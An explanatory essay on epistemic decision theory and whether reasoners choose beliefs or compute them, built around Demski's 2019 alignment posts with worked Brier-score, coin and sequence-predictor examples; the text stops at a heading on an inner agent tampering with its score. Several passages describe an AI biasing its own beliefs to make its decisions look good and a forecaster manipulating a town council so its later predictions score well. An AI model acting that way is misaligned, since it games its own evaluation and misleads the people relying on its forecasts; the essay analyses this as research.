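# Whether reasoning is a search for accurate beliefs or a fixed procedure that produces them

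## Computing a belief and choosing a belief

Reasoning is the process by which a person or a machine forms new beliefs from what it already has, such as observations, earlier beliefs or the premises of an argument. People describe this process in two ways. In the first, the reasoner is an agent whose goal is to be right, and it chooses the beliefs that best serve that goal. In the second, the reasoner runs a procedure that turns inputs into beliefs. These beliefs tend to be accurate because the procedure is a good one, much as a pocket calculator gives correct sums although nothing inside it aims at correctness.

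Another view holds that a reasoner chooses only which inference to make next, not where it leads. A further view holds that a single goal governs both what a reasoner believes and what it does. Philosophers debate these questions in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Computer scientists and psychologists encounter them in the theory of metareasoning, which covers how to decide which computation to perform next and when to stop. Since 2019, researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) have also debated them, partly because an agent that can choose its own beliefs might choose convenient ones.

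### The 2019 exchange

The debate among alignment researchers goes back to a passage in Abram Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Credit assignment is the problem of turning feedback into a better strategy. A company that lost money last year, for example, has to work out which of its decisions caused the loss. Demski argued that this is easy for predictions and hard for actions. If a forecaster gives rain a 30% chance and it rains, the forecaster learns that the number should have been higher. Someone who acts never finds out what the alternatives would have brought.

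Demski tentatively concluded, in a post he labelled "slightly crazy", that a system that learns to act seems to need one part that learns to predict and another that uses those predictions to work out which actions deserve credit. The predicting part would have to be a "protected epistemic layer", out of reach of the rest of the agent. He did not like this result, because such a system tries to maximise utility (a numerical measure of how good an outcome is) in the world but accuracy in its beliefs. That looked to him like "two different consequentialist agents" where there should have been one.

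A commenter objected that describing a predictor as asking how to maximise its accuracy is "a very liberal agentification" of a process that one could more drily describe as asking what is accurate. The commenter's example was a standard sequence predictor, a program that reads a string of symbols and gives probabilities for the next one. The program follows a pre-made plan that happens to increase accuracy, rather than searching through possible beliefs for those with the highest expected accuracy.

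The same comment suggested that, to put belief and action on an equal footing, one might describe a reasoner that searches through inference steps as an agent searches through plans. The commenter thought that people already see difficult abstract reasoning this way. Faced with an integral, they imagine a tree of manipulations they could try. For everyday tasks such as moving through a room, they rely on specialised machinery in the brain rather than searching.

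Demski fully accepted the objection and said that he had overdramatised. He described the real situation as "an agent sitting on top of non-agentic infrastructure". The infrastructure optimises in a broad sense, since it follows a gradient toward accurate prediction, but it is myopic, meaning that it does not plan ahead to become more accurate later. He was also drawn to the proposal but had a worry about it. Highly capable agents do seem to need the option of searching through inference steps, but an agent with that option might bias its own beliefs so that its decisions look good. He added that humans possibly get by with a messy compromise in which "you can't fully choose what to believe".

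They agreed quickly, but it is not obvious what they agreed on. A program that computes its beliefs and a program that searches for the most accurate beliefs could produce exactly the same outputs. Working out whether they would still differ in some way requires some definitions and an example small enough to work through by hand.

### Credence, accuracy and search

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Accuracy is how close credences come to the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0. A common way to measure it is the Brier penalty, the squared distance between a credence and the truth, summed over claims. Suppose somebody has credence 0.75 that it will rain and 0.25 that it will not. If it rains, the penalty is 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. If it stays dry, the penalty is 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125. Lower is better. (Some writers turn the scale round and award a score,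 so that higher is better. Nothing hangs on this.)

Under conditionalisation, the Bayesian rule for learning from evidence, the new credence in a claim is the old credence in it given the evidence. If a reasoner with credences c learns only e, its new credence in a claim a is c(a and e) / c(e), provided that c(e) is above zero.

Search means producing several options, scoring each by its expected result and keeping the best. A system that chooses what to do this way is consequentialist, in a sense that involves no moral theory. A fixed procedure, which can be long and intricate, turns inputs into beliefs without comparing the expected results of alternatives. A system is searching if it scores alternatives by their expected results at any point in its run, so a chess program that compares thousands of continuations is searching even though it executes the same code every time.

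Philosophers use a similar word for a different idea. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Consequentialism* defines its subject roughly as the claim that facts about which beliefs are justified or rational depend solely on how good the consequences are. This is a theory of what makes a belief right, and it does not describe how the believer reaches it. In the simple form of Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, for example, a belief is justified if the process behind it produces a high enough share of true beliefs. The process itself need not compare anything, because a philosopher evaluates it as a whole from outside. An epistemic consequentialist can therefore consistently approve of a reasoner's fixed procedure for its results. The commenter's objection to Demski does not apply to this kind of consequentialism, since it concerns only the idea that the predictor does the comparing.

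### One coin, two reasoners

A reasoner has a coin that is either fair or biased to land heads 80% of the time, and starts with credence 1/2 in each possibility. The coin lands heads. How confident should the reasoner now be that it is biased?

One reasoner, the calculator, only applies conditionalisation. Before the toss, its credence that the coin was biased and would land heads was 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and its credence that the coin was fair and would land heads was 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Its total credence in heads was therefore 0.65, and after seeing heads, its credence that the coin is biased is 0.4 / 0.65 = 0.615. It has considered no other answer. It can also predict the next toss, which makes it a small sequence predictor of the commenter's sort. Weighting the two coins by their new credences gives heads a credence of about 0.685 (0.615 × 0.8 + 0.385 × 0.5).

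The other reasoner, the searcher, considers every credence x between 0 and 1 that it might adopt in the claim that the coin is biased. Let p be the probability of that claim. Adopting x brings a penalty of (1 − x)² if the coin is biased and x² if it is fair, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

Only the last term depends on x, and it is smallest, namely zero, when x equals p. With p = 0.615, staying at 0.5 has an expected penalty of 0.250 and jumping to certainty has one of 0.385. The minimum is 0.237, at x = 0.615. The searcher settles on the calculator's number. (A program that tried only whole hundredths would stop at 0.62, having done about a hundred times the work for a slightly worse answer.)

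But the searcher needs p, the probability that the coin is biased, before it can score any option, and 0.615 is the value the calculator had just computed. The search returns whatever p it starts with. If the searcher used its old credence of 1/2, it would settle on 1/2 and ignore the toss. All the learning from evidence therefore happens before the search begins.

This result holds for any proper scoring rule, and the Brier penalty is one. Under such a rule, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a reasoner who judges by probability P always expects the credence P(q) in a claim q to do best. With a rule that is not proper, the search changes the credence for the worse. Suppose the penalty is the distance from the truth rather than its square. The expected penalty is then p(1 − x) + (1 − p)x, which falls as x rises whenever p is above one half. The searcher would therefore move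 to x = 1 and be certain that the coin is biased after only one toss. So a search over credences leads either to the credence that the reasoner already had grounds for or to one that it had no grounds for.

There is a more interesting version of the search, which does not presuppose the answer. Imagine that the searcher plans before the toss. Its options are now rules: "adopt credence h if the coin lands heads and credence t if it lands tails". Using only its credences from before the toss, it can score every such rule by

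0.4(1 − h)² + 0.25h² + 0.1(1 − t)² + 0.25t²

where 0.1 and 0.25 are the credences that a biased coin and a fair coin, respectively, are in play and land tails. The minimum lies at h = 0.4 / 0.65 = 0.615 and t = 0.1 / 0.35 = 0.286. These are the values that conditionalisation gives. The best rule has an expected penalty of about 0.225, against 0.25 for a reasoner who ignores the toss. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved the general result in 2006: with suitable measures of accuracy, conditionalisation has the highest expected accuracy when the evidence will be one of a set of mutually exclusive possibilities that covers every case.

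So a search can provide a reason to use the rule. But somebody who has done the derivation once can build a reasoner that always applies the rule and never searches. The search is then part of how the procedure came about, but not of how it runs. Much the same may be true of a predictor that became accurate through training, though training is a more complicated case. This seems to be the best way to read the commenter's remark about a pre-made plan. On this reading, the plan may exist because of what it achieves, but the predictor doesn't check what the plan achieves when it forms a belief.

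The formula treats p as fixed while x varies. If adopting a credence could change the facts, as a patient's confidence in recovery might help the patient recover, then p would depend on x, and the searcher and the calculator could arrive at different credences.

### Credences, inference steps and information

So far the searcher has considered only credences. An epistemic action, in the broad sense, is anything a reasoner could select in order to know more or reason better. This includes adopting a credence, taking an inference step, and gathering information. How well search works differs greatly among these three cases.

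An inference step is a single operation of reasoning, such as applying a rule, checking a case or rewriting an integral. For example, to integrate x cos x by parts, one splits it into two factors, differentiates one and integrates the other. Differentiating x leaves the integral of sin x, which is easy to find, and the answer is x sin x + cos x, plus a constant. Differentiating cos x instead leaves the integral of ½x² sin x, which is harder than the original problem. Both steps are valid and neither leads to a false belief, but only the first brings one closer to the answer.

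Here one can choose without knowing the answer, because a rough guess about which remaining problem looks easier is often enough. Programs have long worked this way. James Slagle's early integration program, described in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, transforms a problem into easier ones until the pieces appear in a small table of known integrals. Some transformations count as safe, such as taking a minus sign outside the integral. In *AlphaIntegrator*, Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev (2024) trained a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) to guide the search for the right integration rule, while a separate symbolic engine applies it. The engine permits only mathematically correct operations, so a poor choice by the network can waste time but cannot produce a wrong integral.

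How closely human reasoning resembles tree search is a separate question. In *Reasoning is not search*, a chess player reports doing very little tree search, even though chess seems well suited to it.

Gathering information is the most familiar of the three. A doctor orders a test, and a player of the video game Tetris may turn a falling piece to see whether it fits. In the coin example, the obvious way to do this is to toss again. After one head, the expected penalty of the best credence is 0.237. If a second toss landed heads, the credence that the coin is biased would be 0.719, and if it landed tails, it would be 0.390. Averaging the penalties expected in these two cases, weighted by the chances of a head and a tail, gives 0.213. Tossing again is therefore better than not tossing, and a reasoner who compares the two options learns something that its present credence did not contain.

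But the comparison needed conditionalisation twice, once for each way the coin could land, so the search over tosses depends on the fixed procedure. Choosing to toss is also different from choosing what to believe. The average of 0.719 and 0.390, weighted by their chances, is 0.615 again, so a reasoner who conditionalises cannot expect another toss to move its credence in a direction it likes, only to bring it closer to the truth.

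The four views differ on what a reasoner selects. On the view that a reasoner chooses its beliefs, it selects its credences. On the fixed-procedure view it does not, though defenders of that view can accept that scientists choose their experiments. On the view that a reasoner chooses only its next inference, it selects inference steps, and those steps determine the resulting credence. The view that one goal governs both belief and action covers all three kinds of epistemic action as well as ordinary actions. This last view seems most natural when applied to gathering information, because a second toss takes time, and a reasoner has to weigh a gain of 0.024 in expected accuracy against other uses of that time.

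On this reading, the commenter was consistent, because the objection was to search over credences and the proposal was for search over inference steps. Demski's worry is that a reasoner that picks its own inference steps might examine only the arguments for a conclusion that suits it, and stop once it has enough of them. Even if every step were valid, the reasoner would have come close to choosing what to believe.

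## The view that a reasoner chooses its beliefs to be accurate

People who choose what to believe usually do so for comfort or advantage, but a reasoner that chose its credences only for their accuracy would be harder to fault. Philosophers have worked out in some detail what such a reasoner would believe, in a field called epistemic decision theory or epistemic utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* traces the field's arguments to ordinary decision theory, which sets out what it is rational to choose in a given situation. In the epistemic version, the options are credences and the utility is accuracy. Philosophers then try to derive the rules of rational belief as the best means to accuracy.

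Two such rules are conditionalisation and probabilism, which requires credences to obey the laws of probability, so that the credences in a claim and in its negation add up to 1. Someone who is 60% confident that it will rain and 60% confident that it will not has made a mistake, but it is hard to say where, since either credence would be acceptable alone. In *Who Cares What You Accurately Believe?*, Littlejohn asks why it should matter whether beliefs fit one another if they are supposed to fit the facts, and calls this the problem of pretty patterns. He criticises epistemic decision theory but grants that it seems to have an answer, which is that beliefs that don't fit one another fit the facts less well than they could.

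### The dominance argument

An older answer appealed to money. Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage imagined a miser who receives a dollar for announcing two numbers, one for a claim and one for its negation, and who must later repay part of it, equal in dollars to half the Brier penalty. A miser who announces 0.6 and 0.2 repays 10 cents if the claim is true and 50 cents if it is false. Announcing 0.7 and 0.3 would have reduced the repayment to 9 cents or 49 cents, saving the miser a penny in either case.

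Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, thought that this gave people the wrong kind of reason, because losing money is a practical misfortune and does not show that the miser's beliefs are inaccurate. Joyce kept the argument's form but replaced the miser with an "accuracy miser", who wants only credences close to the truth.

A person with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain receives a Brier penalty of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 if it rains and 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 if it stays dry. With credences of 0.5 and 0.5, the penalty would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in either case. The second pair dominates the first, meaning that it does better however things turn out.

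A picture shows why this always happens. The two credences are the coordinates of a point in a square, with credence in the claim on one axis and credence in its negation on the other. The corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) represent the two ways the world could be, and the pairs that add up to 1 lie on the straight line between them. The Brier penalty is the squared distance from the point to the corner for the actual world. Moving from any point off the line to the nearest point on it reduces the distance to both corners. For credences p and q, this lowers the penalty by (p + q − 1)²/2 in either case, which is 0.02 in the example. No move from a point already on the line reduces both distances, because the line is the shortest path between the corners.

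Joyce proved a much more general theorem, using six axioms for measures of inaccuracy. One requires measured inaccuracy to fall whenever a single credence moves closer to the truth and the others stay the same. Another reflects the thought that "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue": if a change in credences fails to improve accuracy, repeating it should not improve accuracy either. On any measure that satisfies all six, if a set of credences breaks the laws of probability, some alternative that obeys them is more accurate in every possible world.

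Joyce's argument relies on dominance, which doesn't require weighting outcomes by their probability. Roger Rosenkrantz had earlier tried to derive probabilism from the rule that one should minimise expected inaccuracy. Joyce objected that this is circular, because an expectation is a probability-weighted average and only makes sense for somebody whose credences already obey the laws of probability.

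The view depends on which measure of inaccuracy the reasoner tries to minimise. Some philosophers had proposed calibration, where a reasoner does well if, for example, 70% of the claims in which it has credence 0.7 are true. Joyce described an agent that has credence 0.9 in two claims, on strong evidence, and 0.5 in two others. The first two are true and the others false. The agent then learns that exactly two of the four are true, but not which. The sensible response is to lower the 0.5s to nearly zero. But the agent could guarantee perfect calibration by ignoring its evidence and lowering the 0.9s to 0.5, since exactly half of the claims held at 0.5 would then be true. This would make its credences less accurate by the Brier score, raising its penalty from 0.52 to 1.

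Critics have also questioned whether Joyce's axioms describe accuracy. Maher argues in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of the six are implausible and that the argument fails without them. The result depends on how inaccuracy is measured. Joyce's axioms exclude using plain distance as the penalty instead of squared distance. With plain distance, credences p in a claim and q in its negation receive a penalty of (1 − p) + q if the claim is true and p + (1 − q) if it is false. These penalties always sum to 2, so no pair of credences can dominate any other, and the person with 0.6 and 0.6 could not do better in both cases by changing them.

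Littlejohn objects that the theorem compares only credences over one fixed set of claims, and he sees no reason why somebody who wanted to promote accuracy would consider only those credences. A reasoner with no opinions at all has a Brier penalty of zero. One could reply that the theory is about how confident to be in the claims one has opinions on, but then it is no longer simply about getting the best result.

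An accuracy argument can show that a set of credences is bad without showing which set to adopt instead. Suppose someone has credence 0.9 in a claim, as the evidence warrants, and through carelessness 0.6 in its negation. The nearest pair that sums to 1 is 0.65 and 0.35, which dominates the present pair because it is more accurate whether the claim is true or false. The right repair is surely 0.9 and 0.1, but that pair does not dominate the present one, because it is less accurate if the claim is false. People who think that evidence is more basic than accuracy may well press this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* makes what it calls an attempt at an answer by gathering accuracy arguments for the other evidential rules, including conditionalisation.

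### Why each reasoner prefers its own credences

The argument for conditionalisation relies on strict propriety, which the coin example illustrated for a single claim. Under a strictly proper measure such as the Brier penalty, a reasoner whose credences obey the laws of probability expects them to be more accurate than any others. Suppose that Ann has credence 0.7 that the Democrat will win an election and Ben has 0.6. On that claim alone, Ann expects a penalty of 0.21 from her own credence and 0.22 from Ben's, while Ben expects 0.24 from his own and 0.25 from Ann's. Neither has any reason to switch, even though each can understand the other's calculation.

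Strict propriety is better than the alternative, even though it may seem too favorable to the reasoner. Horowitz (2018), in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, repeats an example from David Lewis. The magazine *Consumer Reports* recommends one toaster, but on the next page it names a rival magazine as the best source of advice, and the rival recommends a different toaster, so nobody can follow *Consumer Reports* consistently. A person who had credence 0.7 in a claim but regarded 0.9 as more accurate would have much the same problem.

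If reasoners choose their credences, and each already expects its own to be the most accurate, it is unclear why one would ever change them. Carr (2019), in *A modesty proposal*, explains that this depends on what counts as an option. Strict propriety ranks a reasoner's present credences above any other particular credences, but not above a plan that makes credences depend on how things turn out. The plan "be certain of whatever is true" has the highest expected accuracy of all, though nobody can carry it out.

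### Planning to conditionalise

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, therefore restricted the options to plans that a reasoner could follow. Such a plan specifies which credences to adopt in response to each piece of evidence that might come in, and these must be the same whenever the evidence is the same. Conditionalising does best among these plans on any strictly proper measure, as it does in the coin example.

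*Accuracy-based argument for Conditionalization* (2013), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, gives a short version of the proof, which it credits to Brown. Let c be the reasoner's present credences and let e be one possible piece of evidence. The credences c(· | e), which the reasoner would have after conditionalising on e, obey the laws of probability. By strict propriety, they therefore have the highest expected accuracy when the expectation is calculated using c(· | e). Multiplying that expected accuracy by c(e), the present credence that e will be the evidence, gives the contribution of the e-cases to the expected accuracy of the whole plan, judged from the present. Conditionalising makes each contribution as large as possible, so it also gives the largest total.

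In the coin example, the plan to conditionalise had an expected penalty of about 0.225. Heads contributes 0.65 × 0.237 = 0.154 and tails 0.35 × 0.204 = 0.071. Changing the credence planned for after heads would increase the first number without affecting the second, so there is no trade-off between them.

*An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization* (2018) defends the same rule through dominance instead of expectation.

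The proof depends on the assumption that the possible pieces of evidence are mutually exclusive. Carr reports a result by Miriam Schoenfield that when two possible pieces of evidence could both be true, the most accurate plan is to conditionalise on the fact that e is one's total evidence, rather than on e itself. The Monty Hall problem illustrates the difference. A contestant picks door 1 of three, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that does not hide it, choosing at random if there are two such doors. Suppose he opens door 3. If the contestant conditionalises on "the prize is not behind door 3", her credence that it is behind door 1 becomes 1/2. The better answer is 1/3, which she gets by conditionalising on "the host has shown me that the prize is not behind door 3".

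Greaves and Wallace's result also concerns which update plan a reasoner prefers before the evidence arrives. If the reasoner then ignores that plan and adopts other credences that obey the laws of probability, strict propriety implies that it will expect its new credences to be the most accurate. Carr considers this objection and replies that update plans are the only part of the theory that responds to evidence. The theory's defenders must therefore either hold reasoners to their earlier plans or judge present credences from the standpoint of earlier ones. A reasoner that only looked for the best credences at each moment would have no reason to learn from evidence.

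### Who does the choosing?

These proofs rank credences and plans, and they are valid whether or not anyone chooses either. On a deliberative reading of the theory, believers compare the options and adopt the best, while on an evaluative reading, the theorist compares them to judge credences that the believer formed in some other way.

Joyce's wording allows for both chosen and unchosen beliefs. His central norm requires an agent to "strive" for credences whose likely accuracy is "at least as high as that of any alternative system she might adopt", which sounds like a choice. But he also thinks we should judge full beliefs by their truth, "even those we cannot help holding". He lists several explanations of why truth is the standard. It might be an intellectual obligation, part of what makes a state a belief, or built into our practice of calling people justified. He says his argument does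 not depend on which is right.

Carr writes in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief* that one can take the theory as a system of "third-personal evaluations rather than first-personal guides" to action. On this reading, the theory does not require people to have voluntary control over their beliefs, which many philosophers doubt they have. Horowitz notes that Richard Pettigrew, one of the theory's main defenders, explicitly accepts a consequentialist understanding of it, while other contributors do not see themselves as doing decision theory in this sense. Even Pettigrew's position, as she describes it, is about what makes credences rational, so it need not imply that believers compare possible credences and choose among them.

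The evaluative reading seems safer. Someone whose credences already obey the laws of probability would always decide to leave them alone if they deliberated without new evidence. Deliberation could still help people notice and repair conflicting credences, or adopt a policy for learning.

This reading has a drawback. It is plainly foolish to choose an option when another would be better whatever happens, but if nobody is choosing, it is less clear why being dominated is a fault. Carr makes a related complaint about the formal work, that showing conditionalisation maximises some quantity does not explain why anyone should conditionalise unless the quantity has a philosophical interpretation. She doubts that the usual interpretation is correct, partly because of cases in which a belief affects its own truth.

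### William James's two goals

If credences were options that people chose for their value, people with different values should sometimes choose different ones. In *The Will to Believe*, William James gave believers two commandments, to believe truth and to avoid error. These conflict, because someone could secure every truth by believing everything but would have to believe nothing to be sure of avoiding every error.

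Whether to fully believe a claim depends on how one weighs gaining a truth against avoiding an error. Suppose a true belief is worth R, a false one is worth −W, and suspending judgement is worth 0. Believing a claim then has an expected value of at least zero when one's credence in it is at least W/(R + W). Littlejohn uses this threshold in discussing full belief. It is 0.5 if R and W are equal, and 0.8 if W is four times R. Two people who share a credence of 0.7 can therefore disagree about whether to believe the claim, and each can be right by their own values. Pettigrew's *Jamesian epistemology formalised* (2016) begins with full belief, disbelief and suspension of judgement before turning to credences.

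Horowitz asks whether credences allow the same freedom. She first describes two friends at a diner choosing between fries and ice cream. One prefers salty food and the other sweet, so they should order differently, and if they swapped tastes they should swap orders. She compares this with a case adapted from Thomas Kelly, in which two people have the same evidence about an election. One cares more about believing truth and has credence 0.7 that the Democrat will win. The other cares more about avoiding error and has credence 0.6. Kelly found it plausible that both could be reasonable because their goals differ.

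Epistemic decision theory seems well suited to explaining this, since different measures of accuracy can represent different attitudes to error. But it cannot explain it. Compare the Brier penalty with the logarithmic penalty, which is −ln x for credence x in a true claim and −ln(1 − x) for credence x in a false one. Being certain of a falsehood costs at most 1 under the Brier penalty for a single claim, and an infinite amount under the logarithmic one. One would expect the second to make people more cautious. Yet the expected logarithmic penalty is

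−p ln x − (1 − p) ln(1 − x)

and this is smallest when p/x = (1 − p)/(1 − x), that is, when x = p. A reasoner that dreads error this much still settles on the same credence.

The result holds for every strictly proper measure, and all of them favour conditionalising when evidence arrives. So if the two voters in the election case end up at 0.7 and 0.6, they must have started with different credences, because their different values cannot explain the gap. Perhaps one thought that leads in the polls tend to last and the other thought that they tend to fade. Each friend at the diner can explain the other's order by what the other likes, but each voter can explain the other's belief only by what the other believed before.

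Horowitz concludes that the theory's likeness to practical choice is largely formal. She compares the theory to a version of Kant's ethics rewritten so that right actions always maximise some specially designed value. The rewritten version might approve of the same actions as Kant's, but it would explain poorly why they are right. She suggests that talk of credence as "aiming" at goals is "perhaps best understood as metaphorical".

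A defender can look for cases where values do matter. Sarah Moss described one. In Horowitz's retelling, an evil scientist is about to change your credence from 0.7 to either 0.6 or 0.8 and lets you pick. Under the Brier penalty, both options have an expected penalty of 0.22. Under the logarithmic penalty, 0.6 is better, with an expected penalty of about 0.632 compared with 0.639 for 0.8. So values can determine which credence to choose when the best one is unavailable. Horowitz answers that ordinary disagreements do not involve such restrictions. She also sees no principled way to say which credences are available to a person, since believing is not voluntary in the way that ordering food is.

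One could also allow measures that are not strictly proper. Values would then make a difference, but learning would suffer. Frank Arntzenius pointed out that someone who uses plain distance as the penalty should guess now and stick with the guess, even if they know more evidence will arrive within the hour. To avoid this, they would have to keep two sets of credences, one for learning and one to be scored. One could instead let people conditionalise and then adjust the result up or down to suit their attitude to risk, so that evidence supporting 0.65 leaves one voter at 0.7 and the other at 0.6. Horowitz objects that the adjustment goes beyond the evidence.

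The most promising reply is that the values guide a reasoner's choice of its first credences. Before any evidence, a reasoner has no credences with which to calculate an expectation, so it needs another rule for choosing them. Pettigrew has argued for choosing the credences whose worst possible result is least bad. For a claim and its negation, these are 0.5 each, since any others would do worse if the less favoured of the two were true. A bolder reasoner might use a different rule, start with different credences, and still disagree with a cautious one after years of shared evidence. In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew (2022) draws on James to argue that rationality permits such differences.

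This reply restores a role for values, but an odd one. As Horowitz notes, reasoners would need one decision rule for their first credences and another for the rest of their lives, whereas a taste for salty food affects every meal a person orders. It is also hard to identify a moment when any actual believer chooses their first credences. The reply suits someone designing a reasoner, or judging one from outside, better than it suits a reasoner deciding what to think.

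Horowitz suggests looking for the two goals in inquiry, where people do choose. In the coin example, a second toss lowered the expected penalty by 0.024. Someone who cares twice as much about accuracy will accept twice the trouble to get that toss. But until the coin lands, they should have the same credence of 0.615 as everyone else who started with the same credences.

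## The view that a reasoner follows a fixed procedure

On the fixed-procedure view, a reasoner forms beliefs by following a rule, without deciding what to believe. For example, a reasoner may have to decide whether a second coin toss is worth the trouble, but once the coin has landed, a rule can determine the new credence. Accuracy is an effect of the procedure, and whatever runs it need not have accuracy as a goal. This is easiest to check in machines, because one can follow every step they take.

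### Two predictors, step by step

A Bayesian sequence predictor begins with several hypotheses about how a string of symbols arises. Suppose the string consists of As and Bs and the predictor has three hypotheses, each with a starting credence of 1/3. Under "repeat", each symbol has a 90% chance of being the same as the one before it. Under "switch", it has a 90% chance of being different. Under "coin", both symbols are equally likely.

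The first symbol is A. To predict the second, the program averages the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by its credences, as the calculator did with its two coins. This gives B a probability of (0.1 + 0.9 + 0.5)/3 = 0.5. The second symbol is B. Conditionalising on this raises the program's credence in "switch" to 0.6, leaves "coin" at 0.333 and lowers "repeat" to 0.067, so A now has a probability of 0.713 as the third symbol. If the third symbol is A, another update raises "switch" to 0.757 and gives B a probability of 0.799 as the fourth.

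The program compares its hypotheses only by how probable they made the symbols it has already read. It never measures accuracy or works out which of two credences it could adopt, say 0.7 and 0.8, would bring the lower expected penalty.

Most modern predictors are neural networks, which learn by gradient descent. This method repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a program, called weights, in whatever direction reduces its error. The simplest example has a single weight, w, which is the program's credence that it will rain. Suppose w is 0.3 and it rains. The penalty is (1 − w)² = 0.49, and its slope is −2(1 − w) = −1.4. The slope is negative, so a higher w would have meant a lower penalty. Training moves w against the slope by some fraction of the slope's size. If that fraction is one tenth, w becomes 0.44.

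Training looks more like search, because the slope measures how the penalty would have differed if the weight had been slightly different. The training algorithm makes this comparison for a day whose weather is already known. The trained predictor makes no such comparison when it computes a credence from a new day's inputs by arithmetic.

A large network that predicts a strong chess player's next move may have to work out which moves are good, possibly by comparing how the game would continue after each. It would then be searching over the player's moves, but not over its own credences about what the player will do. The fixed-procedure view is plausible only as a claim about credences, because a fixed procedure for forming them can include a lot of search over other things.

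### Why training ignores later questions

A predictor that does not pursue accuracy might still behave as if it did, if training rewarded whatever made it more accurate in the long run. Demski argued in *Partial Agency* (2019) that training a predictor does not do this, because it is myopic and gives credit for a good answer only to the parts of the network that produced that answer.

Suppose a predictor forecasts every morning whether a bridge will be jammed at eight o'clock, and later whether it will be jammed at nine. The chance of a jam at eight is 1/2 regardless of the forecast. (Forecasts that alter the event they predict raise separate problems.) But the town council reads the eight o'clock forecast, and the higher the forecast, the more traffic the council diverts over the next hour. After a forecast of 0.5, the chance of a jam at nine is 0.5. Each extra 0.1 in the forecast lowers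 that chance by 0.2, so a forecast of 0.75 lowers it to zero. Suppose also that the predictor has learned this pattern and its nine o'clock forecast always matches the true chance. The expected penalties are then as follows.

| Forecast for eight | Chance of a jam at nine | Penalty at eight | Penalty at nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.5000 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.2600 | 0.2100 | 0.4700 |
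| 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.3125 | 0.0000 | 0.3125 |

A reasoner that chose its forecasts to maximize their total accuracy would forecast 0.75 at eight. It would lose 0.0625 on the first question and gain 0.25 on the second.

Suppose that at some point in training a network forecasts 0.75. Gradient descent adjusts this number after eight o'clock just as it did in the rain example. A jam raises it to 0.80 and a clear road lowers it to 0.60. These are equally likely, so the forecast moves on average to 0.70, and over many mornings it drifts back towards 0.5. The nine o'clock forecast doesn't prevent this drift, because it was right, so the slope there is zero and training changes nothing.

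A real network does not store its two answers as separate numbers, so an adjustment that improves one could accidentally preserve the manipulation in the other. Demski agreed but thought the manipulation would be fragile. One part of the network manipulates by giving a worse answer at eight. Any other part that has learned to predict a clear road after a high forecast benefits just as much at nine, without giving a worse answer at eight. He compared these other parts to parasites. As they gain influence, the manipulative part loses it, and eventually the network stops manipulating.

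Below the post, a commenter proposed a simpler explanation, that training algorithms treat each question as an independent sample and so cannot account for the effect of one answer on the next question. Demski at first agreed but then decided that this was irrelevant, because the same thing should happen in Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction is an idealised Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses include every computable pattern, and it does not assume independence.

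A small Bayesian predictor with two hypotheses about the bridge shows why. One hypothesis gives a jam at eight a probability of 0.75, the other gives it 0.5, and both are always right about nine. If the predictor has credence 0.9 in the first, its eight o'clock forecast is 0.725, high enough to clear most of the traffic by nine. But over two mornings, one with a jam at eight and one without, the first hypothesis gives the eight o'clock results a probability of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, while the second gives them 0.25, so the odds on the first shrink by a quarter. The results at nine don't affect the odds, because both hypotheses predicted them equally well. After twenty mornings, half of them with a jam at eight, the odds on the first hypothesis have gone from 9 to 1 in favour to about 2 to 1 against, and the forecast has fallen to 0.58.

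Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, differs here because it can credit an action with later rewards. A network trained this way on its combined score could well settle on 0.75.

Demski described his argument as "very rough intuitions" and asked whether anyone could formalise it. The arithmetic above confirms it for a case with two questions and no shared weights, but does not prove it for large networks. It does show that a process can make a predictor more accurate without making it as accurate as possible, which is hard to explain if we think of the predictor as an agent whose goal is accuracy.

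### Changing the map to fit the territory

One can describe the same behaviour in terms of slopes. The eight o'clock forecast affects the total penalty both because it is scored and because the council reads it. At 0.6, raising the forecast increases the penalty at eight, with a slope of 0.2, and reduces the penalty at nine, with a slope of −0.8. The total slope is −0.6, so a method that followed both effects would raise the forecast towards 0.75, while a method that followed only the first would lower it towards 0.5.

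A "stop-gradient" produces the second result. In machine learning, this is an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when calculating slopes, even though it depends on the weights. Ordinary training of a predictor ignores the council without such an instruction, because the calculation doesn't include it. Demski saw the same structure in game theory's Nash equilibrium, where each player picks the best strategy given what the others do and ignores the possibility that they know this strategy and are reacting to it.

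A credence is more accurate the closer it is to the truth, so a reasoner can improve accuracy by changing either the credence or the world. Someone who is 90% confident that a vase will break can become more accurate by looking more closely at the shelf or by knocking the vase off it. Both reduce the Brier penalty, but only the first is learning. When beliefs and the world disagree, a learner changes the beliefs to fit the world. Demski called this "directionality".

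Demski had long assumed that sufficiently capable agents would tend to use every means of influence they had, and that attempts to restrain them would fail. Learning seemed to him a counterexample. A predictor that ignores the council misses a chance to be more accurate, yet people want a predictor to work this way. He suggested that learning produces such "partial agency" by default, because it requires doing much the same thing repeatedly with feedback each time, which favours whatever works within a single round.

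A commenter doubted that this needed a special explanation, arguing that people want accurate beliefs only as a means to other things and would not break a vase to make a belief about it true. Demski agreed that accuracy is usually a means. But a training procedure for predictors rewards only prediction, so no other goal keeps it from going too far, and it still seems to adjust predictions to fit reality and not the reverse.

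### An inner agent that tampers with its score

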